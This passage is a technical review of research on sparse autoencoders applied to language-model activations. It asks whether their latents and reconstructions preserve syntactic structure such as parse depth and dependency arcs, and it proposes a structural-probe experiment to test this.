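Autoencoders learn some latents that are active on many tokens, even though the sparsity objective penalizes each activation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some are active on as many as half.

Dense latents come from a signal in the model's activations rather than an accident of training. Sun and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones appeared again. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

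Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. For each latent i, Sun and colleagues computed

s_i = largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

The score is close to 1 when another latent points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder, because the two negative cosines have a positive product. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An autoencoder uses such a pair to represent one line, with one latent for each side of the middle. Parse depth would be represented this way if training produced one latent for deeper words and one for shallower words.

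Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds.

| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10 |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current text | Middle layers |
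| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Across layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Near the output |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

None of these is depth, but the researchers did not test for it, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Two of the kinds would also correlate with depth. Hewitt and Manning's chain baseline, in which each word is one level deeper than the word before, has a correlation of 0.27 with true depth, so a latent for position in the sentence would track depth weakly. A latent for meaningful words would track it too, because word class is linked to depth. To show that a latent represents depth, researchers would have to rule out that it represents position or meaningful words instead.

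The nullspace latents are evidence that the size of a direction affects whether it is kept more than the model's use of it does. These latents align with directions that the model's output layer nearly ignores, although those directions hold much of the activation's length. At layer 25, they made up 40% of the dense latents. Deleting one pair changed how certain the model was about the next token, but deleting several others had negligible effects. The reconstruction loss depends on the size of a direction and not on what the model does with it. The objective could therefore drop a tree subspace that the model relied on and keep a larger subspace that matters less.

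Context-binding latents raise a different difficulty, because what they stand for changes from text to text. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of a pair or the other, then asked a second model which idea the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, the answer was "unclear" in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples used for comparison came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Researchers usually name a latent by looking for what its strongest examples have in common. That method would also fail for a latent that marked, for example, the words inside the current subject phrase, if it held a different phrase in each sentence.

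### Why a relation may not get a latent of its own

Sparse training can spread a relation across several latents even when the relation has a fixed direction. Suppose the activation at "dog" is the sum of a word vector of length 0.5 and a perpendicular subject vector of length 0.14. Separate latents for "dog" and "subject" would both be active, with a total strength of 0.64. A single latent that points along the sum needs a strength of only 0.52, so the sparsity objective favors it whether the objective penalizes the number of active latents or their total strength.

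Each such combination needs an extra dictionary entry. Training would probably add these entries for common nouns and leave rare ones to the general subject latent. Researchers call this absorption. A specialised latent represents a broader property, and the general latent stays inactive wherever the specialised one is active. The subject latent would then be inactive on the subject "dog", although x̂ would still contain the subject vector. Zhang and McCoy use word-in-role combinations of the same form, but they defined them in advance, so their results do not show that training without labels tends to produce such latents.

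Several methods try to prevent absorption by organising the dictionary into levels. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent a parent and allows it to be active only when its parent is. One general latent for time expressions has more specialised ones beneath it. The directions of parent and child must also contribute to the same concept, because a dense latent is active so often that it would otherwise count as the parent of almost everything. The tree links latents rather than words and stays the same for every sentence after training, so it is not a parse tree. A hierarchy of latents could place "animal as subject" under "subject", which might keep the general latent active on "dog", but it would not show which verb "dog" belongs to.

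Information scattered across latents can still be recoverable from them as a group. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the cosine between its direction and that of some latent in that run was at least 0.7. Latents reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

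The unstable latents still occupied a similar subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the space but not the individual features. A tree subspace with many relation directions packed into 64 dimensions would be a similar case, so searching for single latents would give a different answer for each dictionary.

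Latents with grammatical descriptions seem to be among the more stable ones. A language model used the word "phrase" in 32.0% of its descriptions of stable latents and 4.1% of its descriptions of unstable ones. It used "substring" in 11.3% and 38.9%, respectively. But "phrase" may just mean a common expression, so this is only weak evidence about syntax.

Reconstruction error does not determine which of several codes an autoencoder learns. Delisle and Tan showed this for the first principal component, which a top-k autoencoder can rebuild with either one aligned latent or many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents matched a latent in another run. Adding a penalty on total strength raised this to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The same ambiguity would apply to any direction that is active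 on every word.

### What each design can isolate

The type of autoencoder also affects which features can have a latent of their own. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. In a standard ReLU autoencoder, and in JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. A top-k autoencoder instead assumes that concepts differ in their angle from the centre and that they all need the same number of dimensions.

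This has a consequence for depth that Hindupur and colleagues do not discuss. If depth runs along a straight line, a ReLU latent can mark words deeper than 3 or shallower than 3, but not only those at depth 3, because they lie between the words at 2 and 4. This is another reason separate latents for each level would require a curve, where a flat boundary could separate one level from the rest. Angle does not isolate a level on a line either, since all points on the same side of the centre have the same angle.

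Hindupur and colleagues tested their account on artificial two-dimensional clusters. They placed some clusters far from the centre, where a flat boundary could separate them, and others closer in, where it could not. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one.

In a second experiment, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. A top-k autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. This matters for trees because a code with one latent for each relation on the path from the root needs more latents for deeper words. If the tree information filled all 64 dimensions on every word and had no sparse description, 20 active latents could not represent it.

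They also trained a two-layer transformer on strings from an artificial English-like grammar and fitted autoencoders to its activations. Different parts of speech took up different numbers of dimensions, so top-k autoencoders needed different values of k to reconstruct them well. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched the parts of speech imperfectly, and the sparsity that gave the best match differed for each part of speech. A new design called SpaDE had at least one latent with an F1 score of 1 for every part of speech. Its latents respond to the distance from a learned point rather than to a direction.

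These are word classes, which do not require a tree. The grammar also generates a tree for every string, so the same experiment could have compared latents with depth or arcs in that tree. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, as word classes do, whereas the relations on a path from the root occur together.

### Equal error, different readouts

Two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and L0 but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with two tokens whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One autoencoder returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per token.

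Suppose we fit a ridge regression, with the penalty that Deshpande uses, to output 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. On the original activations, it predicts 0.50 for the first token. On the first reconstruction it predicts 0.69, and on the second it still predicts 0.50. For a regression that should pick out the second token, the results for the two reconstructions are swapped. The two autoencoders have the same loss, and neither is better overall.

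Deshpande therefore adds a term to the loss that penalises the difference between the predictions of two ridge regressions, one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstruction, for the same random targets. Under squared error, leaving out a direction adds to the loss in proportion to the direction's variance. Under the new term, the amount added levels off once the direction has enough variance for a regression to read it easily. Dropping a direction with 10 times as much variance as the ridge penalty adds 0.83, while dropping one with 100 times as much adds 0.98. Low-variance directions such as those of a tree subspace would thus count for relatively more.

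The test used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and an average of 32 active per token. In three pairs of training runs, the new term reduced the difference between predictions by 10.6 to 11.4%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 0.4%. The new autoencoder was clearly better on 67 to 69% of random targets, and the standard one was clearly better on 9 to 10%.

Random targets do not favour the tree. Deshpande also tried protecting a chosen subspace, using artificial data where the features in that subspace were weaker than the rest. This lowered the median distortion in that subspace from 0.176 to 0.133 without measurably increasing the overall error. The same method could be applied to the tree subspace, though defining that subspace would require a probe trained on parsed sentences. The probe computes its distances from the coordinates of Bh, each of which is a linear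 readout of one activation, so an autoencoder that preserved all the coordinates would also preserve the distances.

Such an autoencoder would reduce loss but not necessarily scattering. Deshpande compared a new and a standard autoencoder for Pythia-160M by training probes on only five latents at a time, for 60 families of concepts. Probes on the new autoencoder scored 0.004 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preserving a readout also did not guarantee that GPT-2 could use the reconstruction. When GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right person's name, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the new reconstructions than with the standard ones.

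### Probes on latents and probes on activations

Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 113 probing tasks to test how much of the information in a model's activations can be recovered from a dictionary's latents. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have from 16,000 to about a million latents. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

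Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the best available method for each task. They selected the method with the highest validation score and reported its test score, with and without latent probes among the options. With latent probes included, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without them.

They expected latents to help more when training data were poor, because a dictionary of meaningful features should make it easier to find the right one. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the balance between classes, and the share of wrong labels. Latents did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. Latent probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks whose test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, including judging whether sentences are grammatical.

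Two results fit the calculation above. Latent probes improved as they used more latents, as expected if properties are spread over several. They also did better with autoencoders that had a higher L0, which are less likely to drop weak signals. Dictionary size made little difference. These results don't show whether the autoencoders lose information or scatter it across many latents, because a probe on 128 latents can fail for either reason.

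The 113 tasks give one label to a whole prompt, so they do not test relations between words. A version that tests for trees would train the structural probe on latent strengths instead of activations. Using all 16,384 latents would show little, because the reconstruction x̂ is a linear function of them and the probe could read anything x̂ contains. A rank-64 probe on that many inputs would also have about a million weights, compared with 49,000 for a 768-dimensional activation, which increases the risk of memorisation. Limiting the probe to a few latents would avoid both problems and test whether the tree is concentrated in those few.

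## What trained dictionaries show about sentence structure

Researchers have looked for sentence structure in trained dictionaries mainly with artificial languages and English. With artificial languages, they know the rules that produced every string, so they can compare each latent with the true structure. With English, they have to validate each interpretation of a latent separately, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. A common check for grammar is to change the latent and see whether the model predicts a different verb form.

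### Brackets, arithmetic and a fragment of English

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages: correctly nested brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "+ 3 5", and a fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects but no agreement or relative clauses. The transformers had two layers and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer.

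Depth in the bracket language is the number of brackets still open before a token, which corresponds to depth in a constituency tree. The arithmetic language has a similar quantity, the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. In "+ 3 5" this number is 2 after the operator, 1 after "3" and 0 at the end. The table gives the correlation between a latent's activation and the property it seemed to track, along with k, the maximum number of latents that could be active on one token.

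| Language | What the latent tracked | Correlation | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 | 128 |
| Brackets | All brackets at depth 0; at depth 1, the first opening bracket and all closing ones | 0.912 | 128 |
| Arithmetic | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 | 16 |
| English fragment | Adverbs | 0.999 | 128 |
| English fragment | Adjectives | 0.985 | 128 |
| English fragment | Verbs | 0.964 | 128 |
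| English fragment | Conjunctions | 0.932 | 128 |

A trained dictionary can therefore contain a latent for depth. The latent marks every depth beyond a threshold, which in one case was 11 when the average depth was 8.3, and is neither graded nor specific to one level. A ReLU latent should behave this way if depth lies along a line, because it cannot isolate a level in the middle. The arithmetic latent does pick out a single value, 1, but that is almost the end of the scale, since the counter reaches 0 only at the last token. The evidence from brackets is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the dictionary could use as many latents per token as the activation has entries, which is hardly sparse.

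Other latents linked matching brackets, usually at low depths. Their strengths fell into a few narrow ranges, and the strength at an opening bracket, together with the depth, determined the strength at the bracket that closes it. These latents are the closest thing to an arc in any of the dictionaries discussed here, since the strengths at the two ends of a link are related. But the same few strengths recur in many pairs, so they do not identify a pair on their own. Depth is enough to identify pairs in a bracket string because a closing bracket always matches the most recent unclosed one, but words in a sentence follow no such rule.

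Menon and colleagues next tested whether the models used these latents. They replaced the first layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, fixed one latent at a chosen strength on every token, and let the model continue. They gave the arithmetic model unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. It added exactly that many whether they fixed the counter latent at zero, at its highest observed strength or at the negative of that strength. In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, so an adjective latent should affect how often nouns appear. Fixing it at 11 different strengths had no visible effect on the mix of word classes or the share of grammatical strings.

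One possible reason is redundancy. The vocabulary has only ten adjectives, so the dictionary has room for a latent for each, and fixing the general adjective latent would leave those in place. The reported tests cover only the counter and the word classes, so it remains open whether the depth and bracket latents affect the model.

The quality of the reconstructions also depended heavily on the language and on normalisation. Menon and colleagues measured the share of a model's strings that were still valid when it ran on the reconstructions. For top-k autoencoders without normalisation, averaged over dictionary sizes and values of k, 99.9% of strings were valid for arithmetic, 92.5% for English and 49.3% for brackets, where validity depends entirely on nesting. Normalising both inputs and reconstructions brought all three below 1%.

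To get latents that do affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the loss. It takes the code l₁ of one token and the code l₂ of the most similar token in the same string, and penalises the difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where g is the rest of the model and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of two codes should thus produce the same blend of the two outputs. With this term, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs changed the next word in the expected way. But the term rewards latents with a nearly linear path to the output, and the models keep track of nesting and counting through attention, which is far from linear. The researchers found no such latents for brackets or arithmetic. The remedy worked for word classes and failed for structure.

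None of the reported latents captures the distinction between subjects and objects in the English fragment. Only a verb or a conjunction can follow a subject noun, while a conjunction, an adverb or the end of the string can follow an object noun, so a model must distinguish the two to generate valid strings. Menon and colleagues report latents only for word classes. Hindupur and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on the same grammar, also compared them only with word classes.

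### Subject and verb in English

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces the latents a model uses to choose the verb form in such sentences. Some mark a noun's number, and others mark the boundary of the phrase or clause that separates the noun from its verb. A boundary latent shows where a constituent begins, but not which noun the constituent modifies.

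*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traced grammatical number through the six layers of Pythia-70M and found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on the output of each attention and feed-forward step rather than on the accumulated activation, so each latent shows what one step contributed. Their prompts come in pairs, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and stop just before the main verb.

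They selected latents whose strengths barely overlapped between the singular and plural prompts. They then changed these latents and measured how strongly the model preferred singular verbs, using the probabilities of 367 pairs such as "goes" and "go". The measure gives more weight to likely verbs and penalises a change that makes the model choose a different verb altogether.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the plural subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing the plural latents from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular latents had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats unmarked nouns as singular. If so, a search for one latent for each number would fail for the singular, even though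 the model reliably distinguishes singular from plural.

Of these, only "plural matrix subject" combines number with a place in the tree, and none of the three encodes an arc. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the subject arc will run from "dogs" to a main verb that has not yet appeared. The "plural noun" latent is active on "dogs", one end of the arc. The "generate a plural verb" latent is active on "sees" because the model predicts the next word from the last word of the input, but "sees" is not an end of the arc. If both nouns were plural, as in "The dogs that the women see", the second latent would not show which noun is the subject of the coming verb.

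The connection between the two words appears as one latent's effect on another. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set the plural latent on "dogs" to its value in the singular sentence, a latent on "sees" that helps select plural verbs changed sharply. They hypothesise that an attention head connects the words through a "subject" direction that the noun's key shares with the last word's query. If so, the arc would be a match between latents on two tokens, as in the attention scores M_pq, and no dictionary entry would represent it.

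Their work also shows why an intervention is not enough to identify a latent. One latent in the fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the last word of the prompt. But in normal use, its activation tracked the noun inside the relative clause ("woman"), and the model did not use it for the main verb. Menon and colleagues found the opposite problem, since their latents had the right correlations but no effect.

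Dictionaries trained with grammatical labels also describe words one at a time. In the 64-entry dictionary of *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, one entry's dominant relation was adjectival modifier (92%), another's was root (80%) and a third's was subject (61%). The top words for the subject entry were "they", "him", "wife" and "husband". "Him" is rarely a subject, so the entry may respond partly to words for people. Zhang and McCoy's word-in-role latents similarly indicate a noun's role but not its verb.

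### Group sizes for word classes

Word classes are a useful comparison because they belong to single words and have agreed labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examines them in layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, using a public autoencoder with 131,072 latents and text from GUM, a treebank of about 250,000 tokens with 17 word classes.

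For each class, they trained a linear classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by how strongly they favoured that class. The size of the group is the smallest number of top-ranked latents such that at least one is active on 95% of the words in the class. These sizes follow from the counts and percentages that the study reports:

| Group size | Word classes |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Coordinating conjunctions (4), punctuation (7), particles (8) |
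| 11 to 20 | Determiners (11), numerals (12), prepositions (16), subordinating conjunctions (17), pronouns (20) |
| 26 to 38 | Symbols (26), auxiliaries (28), nouns (34), interjections (38) |
| 52 to 82 | Verbs (52), proper nouns (60), adverbs (72), adjectives (81), other (82) |

Every class needed more than one latent. The groups of latents for different classes overlapped, and together they contained 498 different latents. A classifier that used only these reached 89% accuracy on held-out text. Group sizes changed across layers, and the group for prepositions had 71 latents at layer 2, 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30.

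The groups were not specific to their classes either. For each class, Bondielli and colleagues divided the rate at which its own group was active by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The average score was 0.27, where 0.06 is chance and 1 would mean that no other group responded to the class. They also found latents that were active on the first word of a sentence whatever its class. When they put "1." in front of the sentence, these latents were active on the new first token instead.

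Word classes with few forms needed few latents, and Bondielli and colleagues interpret the size of each group of latents mainly as a measure of how varied the words are. A group can cover the determiners with one latent for each form and none for "determiner" itself. Their baselines support this interpretation, because a probe on the model's context-free word vectors reached 88% accuracy, the same as the probe on all the latents. Word form is a much poorer guide to grammatical relations, since "dog" can be a subject or an object. A dictionary that mostly tracks word forms would therefore label relations less accurately than it labels word classes.

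### Independence across tokens

Lubana and colleagues prove that a standard autoencoder's training objective assumes independent tokens by reading it as Bayesian inference. If training looks for the most probable codes given the activations, the reconstruction error plays the part of the likelihood, and the sparsity penalty R plays the part of the prior. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is

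P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁) − λR(z₂) − … − λR(z_T)) = exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

When a probability splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent. Here all the factors have the same form, so every position has the same distribution. A top-k autoencoder also applies its limit of k active latents to each token separately. BatchTopK shares a limit across many tokens, which the proof replaces with a fixed penalty for each active latent.

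Parse trees violate the assumption that a latent's activations are independent across words. Every parse tree has exactly one root, so a latent that marks the root should be active on exactly one word in a five-word sentence. If it were active on each word independently with probability 0.2, it would be active on exactly one word in only 41% of such sentences (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴).

The proof shows that the objective gives the encoder no extra reward for marking one root per sentence, though the encoder could still do so if the activations already identify the root. Lubana and colleagues also show that the number of directions in use grows with position in the text, while a standard autoencoder assumes the same distribution of active latents at every position.

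### A predictable part and a novel part

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at position t into two parts that share one dictionary D:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

An attention step computes the predictable code p_t from earlier tokens, with the current token as the query. A standard sparse encoder then encodes what remains as the novel code n_t. Only the novel code has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues trained this model on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predictable part made up about 80% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part.

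The split could matter for trees because the tree subspace is probably a low-dimensional signal present on every word, and the sparsity penalty favors dropping such signals. The predictable code has the same form. Its effective rank, a measure of how many directions it uses, was 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code. A tree signal in the predictable part would incur no sparsity penalty. But the signal might end up in the novel part, because a verb's link to its subject is new information when the verb arrives.

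Lubana and colleagues tested syntax with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong parse. In "The old man the boat", "man" seems to be a noun until the second "the" shows that it is a verb and that "the old" is its subject. They had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". They divided each sentence into subject, verb and object phrase, averaged the token codes within each part, and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

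In standard autoencoders and the novel code, the similarities between phrases differed sharply between garden-path sentences and controls, but in the predictable code they hardly differed. Clusters of tokens grouped by similarity followed the misleading parse in standard autoencoders and the correct parse in the predictable code.

This suggests that the predictable code reflects syntax, but other explanations also fit. The predictable code changes slowly from token to token, so neighbouring phrases would be similar whatever the parse. Some controls also use different words, such as "sailors" for "old", and a code that mostly reflects individual words would change with the words alone. The clusters come from similarities between codes, not from trained distances, and the researchers did not apply a structural probe or compare the clusters with annotated trees. All the sentences are synthetic.

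At "man", Gemma has not yet read the words that settle the parse, so an autoencoder that groups "old" with "man" might be faithfully reproducing a model that treats "man" as a noun. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study how models process garden-path sentences. They found that most of the active features supported one reading and some supported the other, so the model represented both. Many of the important features related to syntactic structure, and some to non-syntactic heuristics. A single clustering of the tokens would hide this mixture.

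In another test, Lubana and colleagues assigned random words to the nine points of a three-by-three grid and gave the model a random walk of 500 steps, written as a list of the words visited. The model learns the grid from the list, and its activations come to resemble the grid's layout. The predictable code reproduced the layout clearly, while the standard codes did so only in part. With the predictable code, replacing the last token's representation with that of another grid point changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine points. No standard code achieved this. Distances on the grid resemble tree distances, but the model had hundreds of tokens to learn them, while a parse tree takes shape within a single sentence.

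### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a study that runs a structural probe on the codes, reconstructions and errors of a sparse autoencoder. The closest work, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), probes codes for syntax, but only for parts of speech. The missing experiment could use the rank-64 probe that Chen and Chin describe in full and the Gemma Scope autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used. It would train the same kind of probe on four inputs.

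| Input | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| Activation x | The model encodes the tree linearly (the ceiling for the other inputs) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | The autoencoder keeps the tree |
| Error x − x̂ | The autoencoder leaves some tree information out |
| Code z, limited to a few latents | The tree is concentrated in those latents |

When the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers should encode each token separately before averaging for the probe, because the encoder was not trained on averages. The decoder is linear, so averaging the codes and then decoding gives the same result as averaging the reconstructions.

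The probe from the original activations, B, can also be applied without retraining. It splits every predicted distance exactly. Let a be the part of B(x_i − x_j) that comes from the reconstructions and b the part that comes from the errors. Then

‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

If the predicted distance between two words is 2.0, made up of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the reconstruction alone gives 1.2, or 60% of the total. If the autoencoder shrank every distance in the sentence to 60%, the spanning tree would stay the same. Comparing UUAS with the average shrinkage would show whether the autoencoder rescales the tree or distorts it.

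The scores on the reconstruction and the error have to be interpreted together, because the reconstruction and the error are computed from the same activation and can both encode the syntactic tree.

| Reconstruction | Error | Few latents | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Kept, and concentrated in a few latents |
| High | Low | Low | Kept, but scattered |
| Low | High | Low | Dropped |
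| High | High | Either | Encoded redundantly, or kept in part |

Researchers can limit the code to a few latents by penalising the length of each column of the probe's matrix. Each column corresponds to one latent, so a column of zeros removes that latent. With 256 latents left, a rank-64 probe has only 16,384 weights.

The grid would cover dictionary sizes from 16,000 to a million and average L0 from about 20 to 200, and report UUAS and distance correlation for each combination. If the tree subspace holds little variance, the score on the reconstruction should rise with L0 and change much less with dictionary size, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for their 113 tasks. Comparing two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights would show how much the few-latent score depends on chance.

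Word order needs the most careful control. Linking each word to the next already recovers almost half of English arcs, so a reconstruction that preserved little beyond position could still score fairly well. Reporting UUAS separately for arcs that span two words or more would address this, since a chain of neighbouring words scores zero on them. A model with random weights, which Diego-Simón and colleagues used, would serve as a second baseline. The probe is weak on long and deep arcs even with the original activations, so scores for x̂ have to be compared with scores for x on the same arcs. Scoring each relation separately, as Vigneaux and colleagues did, would show whether some kinds of arc disappear before others.

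Two further controls would separate a specific loss of syntax from the general effect of compression. The first adds a random vector to each activation, with the same length as the autoencoder's reconstruction error for that token. If this lowers UUAS as much as the autoencoder's reconstruction does, the size of the error explains the loss. The second reconstructs the activations from their top principal components, using just enough to explain as much variance as the autoencoder does. If the autoencoder preserved the tree less well than this second reconstruction, it would be biased against the tree.

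A final step would look for arcs in the code itself. In "The dog barked and the cat ran", a subject latent and a verb latent would be active on "dog" and "ran" just as on "dog" and "barked". The researcher would collect many such sentences and test whether any pair of latents, by being active or by how strongly, distinguishes true subject-verb pairs from mismatched ones.
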